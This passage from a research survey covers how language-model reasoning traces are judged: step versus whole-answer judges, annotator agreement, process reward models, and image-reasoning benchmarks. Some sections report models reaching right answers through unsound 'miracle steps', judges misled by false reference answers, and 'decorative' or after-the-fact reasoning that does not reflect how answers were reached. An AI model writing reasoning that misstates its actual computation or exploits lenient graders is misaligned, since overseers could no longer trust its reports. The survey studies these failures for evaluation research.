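A judge can also divide an answer into separate claims instead of steps. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways for a judge to decide whether a reference text supports an answer fully, partially or not at all. The judge could check each claim in the answer, check whether the answer covered each claim in the reference, do both, or judge the answer as a whole. These are the accuracies for GPT-4.1 on three sets of 400 answers:

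| What the judge does | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each claim in the answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| Judges the answer as a whole | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| Checks coverage of each reference claim | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Checks claims in both directions | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% |

The more accurate method depended on the dataset. On ASQA and QAMPARI, judging the answer as a whole was more accurate than checking its individual claims for all four judge models tested. On TruthfulQA, checking claims was slightly more accurate for all four, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The bad answers in TruthfulQA are mostly common misconceptions, which contain a false claim for the judge to find. The bad answers in ASQA and QAMPARI are incomplete, and a list of an answer's own claims does not show what is missing.

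The study tested short answers rather than reasoning traces, and Zhang constructed its main labels instead of collecting them from human judges. Zhang used copies of the reference as fully supported answers and half of the reference's answers as partially supported ones. These ASQA labels depend almost entirely on how much of the reference an answer covers, so the high accuracy of checking coverage is unsurprising.

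Human labels gave a different ranking. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all from ASQA. These nine had the constructed label "partial" because they left something out, but Zhang accepted them as factually correct. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US constitution but not the date Congress passed it. Against Zhang's labels, all three judge models did best when checking the answer's claims, with 54 or 55 right out of 60, and worst when checking coverage, with 50 to 52. The differences are only a few answers labelled by one person, but they show how a stricter or looser idea of "supported" can reverse the ranking.

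### How far people agree with each other

Agreement with human labels means less if another person would have labeled the same reasoning differently. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students assessed GPT-5.4's reasoning on freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court's analysis has four steps, including asking whether an interference was lawful and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The students recorded whether each step was present, rated how thorough it was from 1 to 5, and rated how concise the whole response was.

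| Judgement | Level | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step is present | Step | 97% | 0.14 |
| Step is thorough | Step | 87% within one point | 0.09 |
| Response is concise | Whole response | 91% within one point | 0.11 |

Agreement corrected for chance was low at both levels. Raina and colleagues call this a known artefact, because almost all ratings were near the top of the scale, where chance agreement is very high. That reasonably explains the statistic, but the students also failed to agree on the rare cases that matter most. The published averages imply that only 13 of 720 ratings marked a step as missing. All 13 were for the 11 steps on which the students disagreed, so no step was marked as missing by all three. Their labels would be a poor test of whether a judge can detect missing steps.

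Three language-model judges rated the same responses. They agreed with each other on thoroughness more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09). But their correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 to 0.33 for the thoroughness of steps and 0.23 to 0.28 for the conciseness of whole responses, so neither level was clearly better. The judges' agreement may therefore reflect tendencies the models share. The judges also matched the students' labels on whether a step was present 96–98% of the time, but a judge that always answered "present" would have done about as well.

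People can agree much better when they follow detailed rules. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently judged each of 2,598 answers to questions that require combining several facts. While labelling steps, they saw the evidence but not the submitted answer, so that the answer was less likely to bias their labels.

| Judgement | Level | Raw agreement | Alpha |
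|---|---|---|---|
| Step is supported | Step | 95.1% | 0.73 |
| Every step is supported | Whole trace, from step labels | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Trace addresses the question | Whole trace | 97.1% | 0.74 |
| Trace establishes the submitted answer | Whole trace | 97.7% | 0.80 |
| Final answer is correct | Answer | 99.7% | 0.99 |

Raw agreement on steps was slightly lower here than in the legal study, but alpha was much higher because about 10% of the steps were unsupported and the annotators often agreed on which ones. When one annotator marked a step as unsupported, the other did too about 75% of the time.

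The annotators disagreed about the support for at least one step in 22.9% of responses, but they disagreed about whether every step was supported in only 10.1%. So in more than half of the responses with a disputed step, they still reached the same overall verdict. A whole-chain judge could therefore agree with people more often than a step judge simply because its task leaves fewer details to dispute.

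Some disagreement among annotators comes from unclear criteria, such as which obvious steps a trace may leave out, rather than from careless labelling. Lee and Hockenmaier suggest a large set of labels for omissible steps to make these judgements more consistent. Hiring more experts without first clarifying the criteria would be expensive and would mostly give a more precise measure of the disagreement.

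### What could reconcile the results

The CaSE and *iOSWorld* comparisons differed in what the judge received and what the labels measured, which may explain why less context helped in CaSE and more helped in *iOSWorld*. The CaSE judge still received every step up to the one it was judging, while the per-screenshot judge in *iOSWorld* received no earlier screenshots. Whether a step follows from earlier ones depends only on those steps, but whether an agent completed a task can depend on the entire run. For example, a booking made at step 10 no longer counts if the agent cancels it at step 20.

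Automated judges may therefore agree best with people when they read the material people were asked about and rate the same unit that people rated. This would also explain why checking an answer's own claims worked for misconceptions but not for omissions. It remains a hypothesis because these studies used different models, tasks and labels.

Testing which score agrees better with human judges would require comparing judges on the same set of traces. At least two people would label each step without seeing what follows, then give a separate verdict on the complete trace. One judge model would label the steps twice, once after reading only the earlier steps and once after reading the whole trace, and would also give a verdict on the whole trace. Researchers could then compare each kind of verdict with the matching human label, and use several aggregation rules to turn the step labels into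 chain verdicts. Besides kappa, they would need to report agreement on wrong steps alone and how often a second person agreed with the first.

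## What do good scores at either level fail to show?

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound, especially on hard problems. The *ProcessBench* error rates given earlier illustrate this. Zheng and colleagues collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, and the rates count only those with right answers:

| Problem set | Solutions with right answers | Of these, with a faulty step | Share |
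|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Of all 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions, including those with wrong answers, 75.9% contained an error. Twelve Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier wrote the solutions, and all twelve had higher error rates on harder problems. The experts also counted missing justifications as errors, so some of these solutions have gaps rather than false statements.

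*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar rate for olympiad-level problems. People checked the reasoning behind 117 correct answers and found it sound in 49.6% of cases. In one of the three problem sets, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning.

### How bad reasoning reaches a right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such cases into six kinds. They studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on outcome rewards.

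| Kind of fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then assuming the rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value of x after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
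| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Miracle steps suggest that the model had access to the answer without the working. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of fault. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had memorised some answers during pretraining, although their test can't rule out other shortcuts.

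Such solutions inflate pass@N. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model found the right answer to about 58% of the problems, but did so with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. Mang and colleagues then trained a model with a reward that scored the whole trace against a rubric for each problem. This raised the share solved with sound reasoning to 62.6% and reduced miracle steps by 71%. A whole-chain score can therefore discourage bad reasoning if it depends on the working as well as the answer.

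Stronger models made the same kinds of mistake less often. They were tested on 32 questions chosen because the small model had reached correct answers to them only through unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

### A faulty step in a good argument

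A wrong step does not always undermine the argument for the answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 contained a false step, or 15.6%. The errors fell into four groups:

- Eight were in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired them before its conclusion.
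- Seven were in side remarks that the answer did not depend on.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer.
- Two were in the argument that supported the answer.

One of the last two questions was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but the reason it gave was a decrease in amplitude, not frequency. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. A judge that rejects any trace with a false step should reject all 24 solutions, while one that checks only whether the argument supports the answer should reject two.

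These counts are less certain than the answer labels. The lead author settled the location of the error in 16 of the 24 cases, and the labellers knew the correct answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors.

### Judges that know the answer

When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight language-model judges the reference answers, average balanced accuracy at deciding whether a trace contained an error rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. The improvement came mainly from traces with wrong answers, where the share of flawed solutions the judges caught rose by about 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed traces with correct answers, the share they caught fell from about 52% to 44%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

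A program that only compared final answers would get 88.8% balanced accuracy on the same data, higher than the average judge, while detecting none of those 24 errors. A judge can therefore have high balanced accuracy even if it barely checks the reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges false reference answers. When the false reference matched a trace's own wrong answer, the judges flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these traces than with the true reference, and 39 points fewer than with no reference. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact first error without a reference. The judges accepted the trace in 2 of these cases when given the true answer, and in 98 when given the matching false answer.

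False references also made judges flag errors that weren't there. When the reference contradicted the correct answer of a flawless trace, flagging rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags placed the error in the middle of the reasoning rather than at the conclusion. This could happen without anyone planting a false answer, because 16 of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely had a faulty reference answer.

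Judges that saw one step at a time, with later steps hidden, scored lower than judges that read the whole trace without a reference. Their average balanced accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 63.7%, and they located the first error in 19.6% of flawed traces, compared with 26.1%. In the CaSE study, hiding later steps improved agreement with step labels. In this test, a false alarm on any step counted as rejecting the whole trace, which may explain part of the difference.

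### Sound steps that do not support the answer

The opposite failure is a trace with no faulty step that still does not justify its answer. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu and colleagues call a trace locally sound if the evidence and earlier steps support every substantive step. A response is globally sufficient if it meets two conditions:

- Alignment: the trace pursues what the question asks.
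- Closure: the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the submitted answer.

In one example, a model must identify which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The trace correctly gives Norman Jewison (born 1926) as the director of *Moonstruck* and Nicole Holofcener (born 1960) as the director of *Please Give*. It concludes that Jewison was born first, but the final answer is *Please Give*. The evidence supports all five steps, and the trace addresses the question, so local soundness and alignment hold. Closure fails because the steps establish that the answer is *Moonstruck*.

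A step judge would miss this error only if the submitted answer were left out of what it judges. Chu and colleagues do not count that answer as part of the trace. If they counted it as a sixth step, a judge could reject it for contradicting the fifth, just as it could reject an answer of 29 after a calculation that gives 31.

Human annotators labeled the study's 2,598 responses. Each question came with enough evidence to answer it.

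| | Globally sufficient | Globally insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Every step sound | 1,914 | 145 |
| At least one unsound step | 371 | 168 |

Of the 313 responses that failed globally, 145 (46.3%) contained only sound steps. Chu and colleagues call this a local-global gap. In 69 of the 145, the trace established the correct answer but the model submitted a different one, as in the film example. In 51, the trace addressed the wrong target, and in 25 it stopped before establishing the answer.

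The 371 responses that were globally sufficient despite an unsound step are not necessarily good arguments. Closure takes the trace's claims as true, so a conclusion can follow from a false premise. But at least 172 of the 371 had the correct answer, and rejecting every trace with an unsound step would discard those too.

Checking answers against a reference would catch most of the local-global gaps, because 132 of the 145 responses with these gaps had wrong answers. Without a reference, ordinary evidence checkers are little help. Chu and colleagues tested three of them, along with one judge for alignment and one for closure. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable responses.

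| Detector | What it checks | Local-global gaps caught | Responses with unsound steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | Evidence supports the response | 11.0% | 40.8% |
| VeriScore | Evidence supports the response | 9.7% | 39.5% |
| AlignScore | Evidence supports the steps | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Alignment judge | Trace addresses the question | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| Closure judge | Trace establishes the answer | 42.8% | 13.7% |

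The alignment and closure judges had no access to the evidence, so they could not check individual facts instead. They also caught different failures. The alignment judge found 66.7% of the traces that pursued the wrong target, while the closure judge found 56.5% of those that established one answer and submitted another. The counts imply that flagging a response when either judge finds a fault would catch between 61% and 81% of the gaps, but could wrongly flag up to 10% of reliable responses.

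Training can improve individual steps while making this failure more common. When Chu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on well-supported responses, accuracy and local soundness improved on average, but the rate of local-global gaps rose from 5.4% to 10.4% or more. On MuSiQue, the hardest of their three question sets for the original models, the rate reached about 26% for all three models. GPT-5.6 Sol provided the labels for this comparison.

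Their own training method, E-CLOSURE, uses pairs of examples in which a change to the evidence, question or trace should change what follows from it. For example, the model should prefer *Moonstruck* when given the original trace and *Please Give* when the trace is edited to favour it. E-CLOSURE reduced the average rate to 6.2%, still slightly above the original models' rate, and raised accuracy to 92.8%.

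### Judging the overall course and the steps

An evaluator could assess both the individual steps and how they fit together. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* by comparing two traces at a time. Their macro level covers the overall course of the reasoning, such as whether its branches are necessary and stay on the problem. Their micro level covers individual steps, including whether they are valid and concise.

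Their method first turns each trace into a graph:

1. Split the trace into steps.
2. Have a language model choose which earlier steps each new step continues from.
3. Merge unbranched runs of steps into larger blocks.
4. Summarise each block and how it connects to the others, for the macro comparison.
5. Extract the full text of the main path from the question to the answer, for the micro comparison.

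A language model then compares the two traces on efficiency and effectiveness at each level and combines the four judgements into one preference. It repeats the comparison with the traces in the opposite order and keeps only consistent preferences. The micro comparison covers only the main path, so it can leave out mistakes in abandoned branches, but it can also leave out useful checks made outside that path.

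Running this whole process on every trace would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used about 103,000 preferences to train an 8-billion-parameter thinking reward model (TRM). It gives each trace a single score r. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that trace A is better than trace B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A trace that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being the better trace. All the training traces had correct answers, so the TRM had to learn differences in reasoning quality rather than correctness.

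On 1,497 held-out pairs, the four evaluators chose the preferred trace this often:

| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 46.3% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, comparing raw traces | 78.6% |
| TRM | 88.6% |

The TRM's lead is unsurprising because its training and test labels came from the same process. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced those labels with the help of the graphs. When it judged pairs without the graphs, it declared 232 ties, which counted as errors, and was right on 93% of the remaining pairs. The graphs may therefore help mainly when two traces differ in organisation. The Qwen PRM's near-chance result does not show that it is bad at finding errors, since a trace could be preferred only because it is less repetitive.

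Tests of answer accuracy are better evidence that the TRM is useful. Choosing among 16 Qwen3-8B solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, the TRM reached 64.0% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for a single solution. It matched or beat the two PRMs in these tests, even though its training never contrasted right answers with wrong ones. Any reasonable way of choosing among 16 attempts would produce some of the 19.3-point gain.

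For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues combined the TRM's score with an answer check v, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

reward = v × (0.8 + 0.2 × sigmoid(r)),

where the sigmoid function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Wrong answers always earn nothing, and correct ones earn between 0.8 and 1. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised average accuracy over the answer check alone from 27.9% to 31.8% on science and general reasoning, and from 20.4% to 24.2% on mathematics. But a correct answer reached by a miracle step would still earn at least 80% of the maximum reward. The comparisons also don't show how much of the gain came from judging the overall course and how much from judging the steps.

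### Steps that change the likely answer

All these evaluators judge the text, but a well-written step may have had no effect on the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A sound trace may be unfaithful, because the model could have reached its answer first and then written a valid argument for it.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a step's importance by its advantage, which they define as how much the step changes the probability of the trace's own final answer. They estimate this probability by sampling continuations, as is done for Monte Carlo labels, and use 50 per step. They count a step as consequential if its advantage is probably above 0.1 or below −0.1.

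For the pens trace, the probability of answering 31 might be 0.95 before step 1, then 0.95, 0.60, 0.94, 0.98 and 1 after the five steps. Step 2, the wrong subtraction, has an advantage of −0.35, and step 3, which points out the problem, has an advantage of +0.34. Step 1 calculates the total of 36 pens, which the solution needs, but its advantage is zero because the model would almost certainly have calculated that total anyway. A step with zero advantage did not change the expected outcome, but the solution may still depend on it, a limit that Du and colleagues acknowledge.

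Two steps can look almost the same but differ greatly in advantage. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and the probability of its final answer did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in one point's coordinates and found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the consequential steps from the text. In the main test, which used mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only about 2% of steps were consequential. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a judge ranks consequential steps above the others. Random ranking would score about 0.02. A perfect score was impossible because the labels came from a limited number of samples, so Du and colleagues estimated a ceiling by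 using half of the samples to predict labels from the other half.

The best prompted judge scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with incorrect answers, about half the ceiling of 0.6. On solutions with correct answers, they reached only 0.065 to 0.10, against ceilings of 0.51 to 0.64. They may have scored higher on solutions with incorrect answers partly because the consequential step in those solutions was often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

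A PRM that accurately labels steps as right or wrong may still give little indication of which steps mattered to the outcome. This isn't necessarily a fault in the PRM, because its labels don't measure importance, but it is a problem for anyone who uses step scores to explain how a model arrived at its answer.

Du and colleagues also found that many outcomes were likely from the start. With thinking mode on, the chance of reaching the correct answer stayed above 50% throughout the trace in 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, compared with 24% with it off. They conclude that thinking mode helps mostly because more problems are effectively solved before the first step. But the sampled continuations still contain reasoning, so a high starting probability could also mean that the model reliably works out the answer in those continuations.

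In another test, they asked the model to judge 100 personal disputes, with and without a hint that favoured one verdict. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. The model still wrote out its reasoning when given the hint, but that reasoning rarely changed the likely verdict.

### Changing the numbers in a step

A different test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly change the numbers in a step, then prompt the model to answer immediately. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two effects on the probability of the original answer. If changing the step lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.5 with the earlier steps intact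 and from 0.4 to 0.2 with them changed, its TTS is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3.

A step can have a high TTS even when its advantage is zero. Step 1 of the pens trace has zero advantage, but if its total were changed to 38, the model might well answer 33, which would give the step a high TTS.

On MATH problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a 2026 model, and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B had a TTS of 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call these steps "decorative". As evidence that many low-scoring steps were dispensable, removing the lowest-scoring half largely preserved one large model's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

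The method can still underrate useful steps. The model has to answer right after the altered step, so an early step in a long solution may have little effect on that answer even if later steps build on it. Some steps, such as the choice of approach, also contain no numbers to change.

### When the model settles on an answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, instead look inside the model for signs that it has already reached an answer. After each step, they apply the logit lens, which passes the model's internal state through its output layer to see which words it gives high probability. They treat the model as committed once the correct answer has a probability above 0.3, then check whether that answer has appeared in the text so far. Alignment is the share of steps on which these two checks agree.

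In a ten-step trace, the internal signal might appear at step 3 and the written answer at step 9. Both are absent at steps 1 and 2 and present at steps 9 and 10, so they match at four of the ten steps and alignment is 40%.

Average alignment was 61.9% across nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems, but it depended heavily on the task. Qwen2.5-32B reached only 4.4% on a planning task, while some smaller models exceeded 90% on tests of logic and general knowledge.

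Li and colleagues also sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0% of detections, was a step written after the internal signal had settled. They call these steps "confabulated", meaning only that the signal barely changed; the text may still be true. Replacing the text of steps that fitted only this type changed final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is good evidence that many of them did not affect the answer. In a separate test, cutting the trace off at such a step gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it off at a random step.

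Judges that read only the text usually missed this pattern, in which reasoning continues after the answer has settled. Three language models used as judges mostly gave the same labels for the type of mismatch, but they labelled 82% of the cases as the evaluated model settling on its answer too early.

The 61.9% figure measures timing, and its proxy has several weaknesses. Li and colleagues note that it may miss an answer that spans several tokens or that the model represents in a form the logit lens can't read. It also tracks the correct answer rather than the answer the model gives. If a model settles on a wrong answer with high confidence and the correct one never comes up, neither signal appears and the trace counts as perfectly aligned. The text check can also err, because an answer can appear in a list of options before the model chooses it. All nine models had between 7 billion and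 32 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply to larger ones.

A high score at either level does not show what actually determined the model's answer, because a step can be correct and useful even if the model wrote it after settling on that answer. Someone monitoring a model for hidden motives needs to know what determined the answer, while a student reading a proof needs a valid argument, whether or not the model used it to reach the conclusion.

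## What changes when the problem includes an image?

A vision-language model can misread an image and then reason correctly from the wrong facts. The misreading is a perception error. A reasoning error is a faulty inference or calculation from facts the model read correctly.

Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 40 boxes of pens on Monday and 60 on Tuesday, and the question asks by what percentage sales rose. A model writes:

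1. The Monday bar is at 40.
2. The Tuesday bar is at 50.
3. The increase is 50 − 40 = 10.
4. 10 / 40 = 0.25.
5. Sales rose by 25%.

The right answer is 50%. Step 2 misreads the chart, and steps 3 to 5 follow validly from it. A judge without the chart has no basis for rejecting any step. If the judge is given the chart, it should reject step 2, and its verdict on the later steps depends on how it treats valid reasoning from an earlier mistake.

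In another trace, the model might read both bars correctly, calculate 60 − 40 as 10, and give the same wrong answer. A judge could catch this reasoning error from the text alone. An answer check marks both traces wrong, although correcting the first requires rereading the chart and correcting the second requires redoing the subtraction.

Models misread text questions too, but a judge can check the trace against the wording of the question. With a chart, the judge has to read the image itself and may make the same mistake as the model. A judge that also misreads 60 as 50 would approve step 2 and reject a trace that correctly says 60.

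### Naming the kind of error

In January 2026, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, tested whether models can tell such errors apart. They had GPT-5 write traces that each contained exactly one error, and 20 experts discarded those with incoherent or ambiguous errors. After a further quality check, 1,997 of the original 10,000 traces remained. The errors are of four types, shown here with examples from the bar chart:

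| Type of error | Example | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | Reading the Tuesday bar as 50 | 31.9% |
| Reasoning | Calculating 60 − 40 as 10 | 11.7% |
| Question comprehension | Giving the increase in boxes, not the percentage | 12.4% |
| Knowledge deployment | Dividing the increase by Tuesday's sales | 44.1% |

When 12 models were told that each trace contained an error and asked to name its type, the best, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 66.65% of the time. Human experts scored between 76% and 90%. Always answering "knowledge deployment" would score 44.1%, higher than three of the models.

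In a harder version, the models could also answer that there was no error. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell to 61.39%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 39.5% to 18.1%. Every trace in the benchmark contains an error, so this version shows how often models miss errors but not how often they report errors in correct traces.

Shi and colleagues then gave models the original questions along with different information about a flawed trace. These are the accuracies on 200 questions:

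| Information given | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Flawed trace | 82.5% | 80.5% | 74.0% |
| Flawed trace and the wrong step | 84.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Flawed trace and the type of error | 90.5% | 89.5% | 76.5% |

Pointing out the wrong step raised all three models' accuracy by 1.5 points, or three questions, over giving them the flawed trace alone. Naming the type of error added 8 to 9 points for the two stronger models. A low step score marks the wrong step but not the type of error, so it doesn't indicate whether the model should look at the image again or check its arithmetic.

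### VisualPRM and VisualProcessBench

In *VisualPRM* (March 2025), Wang, Gao and colleagues presented an 8-billion-parameter PRM for image problems and a benchmark for testing such models. They collected four solutions to each question, split each solution into at most 12 steps, and sampled 16 continuations per step. They used hard Monte Carlo labels, so a step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. The dataset has about 400,000 solutions and 2 million steps, which implies roughly 32 million continuations. About 10% of the steps are wrong.

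VisualPRM takes the image, the question and the steps so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. Wang and colleagues trained it on every step, including those after the first error. Leaving out those later steps slightly lowered accuracy in best-of-eight selection, from 41.1% to 40.6%.

The VisualProcessBench benchmark contains 2,866 solutions with 26,950 human-labelled steps. The solutions come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the questions come from five existing datasets, four of them in mathematics. Annotators marked 16,585 steps as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral, which means they contained no reasoning or added nothing. Evaluations leave out the neutral steps.

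Thirteen people did the labelling in three days, and they could see the correct answers. That is about 690 steps per person per day, or 40 seconds a step in an eight-hour day. Labelling the olympiad proofs in *Hard2Verify* took more than 20 times as long per step. Wang and colleagues reviewed about 10% of the solutions and sent back any batch in which they found errors, but the labelling was so fast that some subtle mistakes probably remain.

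The benchmark's measure is macro-F1. If P is the precision for a label and R the recall, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 = (F1 for correct steps + F1 for incorrect steps) / 2.

InternVL2.5-8B, an open vision-language model, approved most steps and rarely caught an error. Its F1 was 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 48.0.

Macro-F1 scores look higher than the balanced F1 scores given earlier. A judge that approves every step has a balanced F1 of 0, but its macro-F1 on this mix of steps would be about 41. Wang and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing, but a fair coin would score about 48 because 68% of the steps are correct. InternVL2.5-8B therefore did no better than chance. VisualPRM scored 62.0, GPT-4o 60.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 62.3.

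### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer evaluators have improved only slightly on the score of 62. *VRPRM* (2025) describes a PRM that writes out its reasoning before scoring the steps. It scored 7 points higher than VisualPRM after training on about a tenth as many examples.

In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (September 2025), Ong, Pala and colleagues trained process reward models (PRMs) on labels for perception as well as reasoning. Their 3-billion-parameter PRM scored 61.9 and their 7-billion-parameter one 58.6, even though the training data contained only elementary mathematics.

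*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) introduced BayesianPRM to correct a bias in Monte Carlo labels. These labels often come from a stronger model than the one the PRM later scores, and a PRM trained on such labels overestimates the weaker model's chances of success.

BayesianPRM has 20 scoring heads on one shared network. A second network estimates how reliable each head is for the trace so far, and a formula then shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores. If two heads rated equally reliable give 0.6 and 0.7, their weights under the published settings are 0.88 and 0.12, so the step scores 0.61 instead of the 0.65 that equal weights would give.

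| Evaluator | Date | Source | VisualProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | March 2025 | Wang and colleagues | 62.0 |
| VRPRM | August 2025 | *VRPRM* | 69.2 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-3B | September 2025 | Ong and colleagues | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | March 2026 | *Grounding the Score* | 67.1 |
| EVPV-PRM | March 2026 | *Grounding the Score* | 67.5 |
| BayesianPRM | October 2026 | Qiao and colleagues | 62.2 |

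BayesianPRM beat an ordinary PRM trained on the same kind of data by 2.4 points, but it only matched VisualPRM's score from 19 months earlier. Qiao and colleagues define their overall score differently, as a micro-F1 over all steps at once. Averaging BayesianPRM's macro-F1 scores on the five question sets, weighted by number of solutions, gives about 61.8, so the definition probably makes little difference.

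### Checking visual claims before scoring a step

A PRM can give a misread step a high score because the step is fluent and plausible. *Grounding the Score* describes a case in which VisualPRM rewarded a step that assumed a cylindrical hole that wasn't in the picture. The paper names visual misinterpretation as the main cause of wrong steps on VisualProcessBench, and proposes checking the visual claims separately. Its method, explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), works as follows:

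1. The model solving the problem states which visual fact each step relies on, if any.
2. A separate extractor reads the image once and lists the facts it finds, such as lengths, table entries and which lines are parallel.
3. A matching function compares each claim with this list and gives it a support score between 0 and 1.
4. The geometric mean of the support scores gives the solution's visual reliability, r.
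5. Each step that relies on the image has its score multiplied by 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r − τ))), which is close to 0 when r is well below the threshold τ. Other steps keep their scores.

In the bar chart trace, steps 1 and 2 contain visual claims. If the extractor reads the chart correctly, their support might be 0.95 and 0.05, so r is about 0.22. With illustrative values of τ = 0.5 and β = 10, the multiplier is about 0.06.

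EVPV scores steps from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right). If a PRM gave all five steps 0.9, steps 1 and 2 would fall to 0.05, which is nearly neutral. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the trace's geometric mean would drop from 0.95 to 0.75. A similar trace with both bars read correctly would keep a score of about 0.95 and rank higher.

Step 1 loses its good score even though its reading is correct, because the reliability score covers the whole solution. The paper acknowledges this limit and also notes that a model may fail to declare that a step relies on the image, in which case the step keeps its full score.

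Adding EVPV raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench from 67.1 to 68.6 and that of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, from 58.5 to 65.5. The paper's own PRM scored 67.5, and removing the extracted facts lowered this to 62.1. Shuffling the facts instead, which kept their text but broke the relations, lowered it to 59.8. A text-only judge that received the facts but not the image scored 54.9, so the facts could not replace the image.

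These gains probably come from the extracted facts rather than from the multiplier. On VisualProcessBench, a step counts as correct if its score is above 0, and multiplying a score by a positive number can't change its sign. But the judges also received the extracted facts as evidence, which could change their verdicts. The multiplier can affect best-of-N selection, where the size of each score matters.

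For that test, InternVL2.5 models of three sizes wrote eight solutions to each question. These are the average accuracies over six benchmarks, recalculated from the individual results:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Single solution | VisualPRM | EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 41.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

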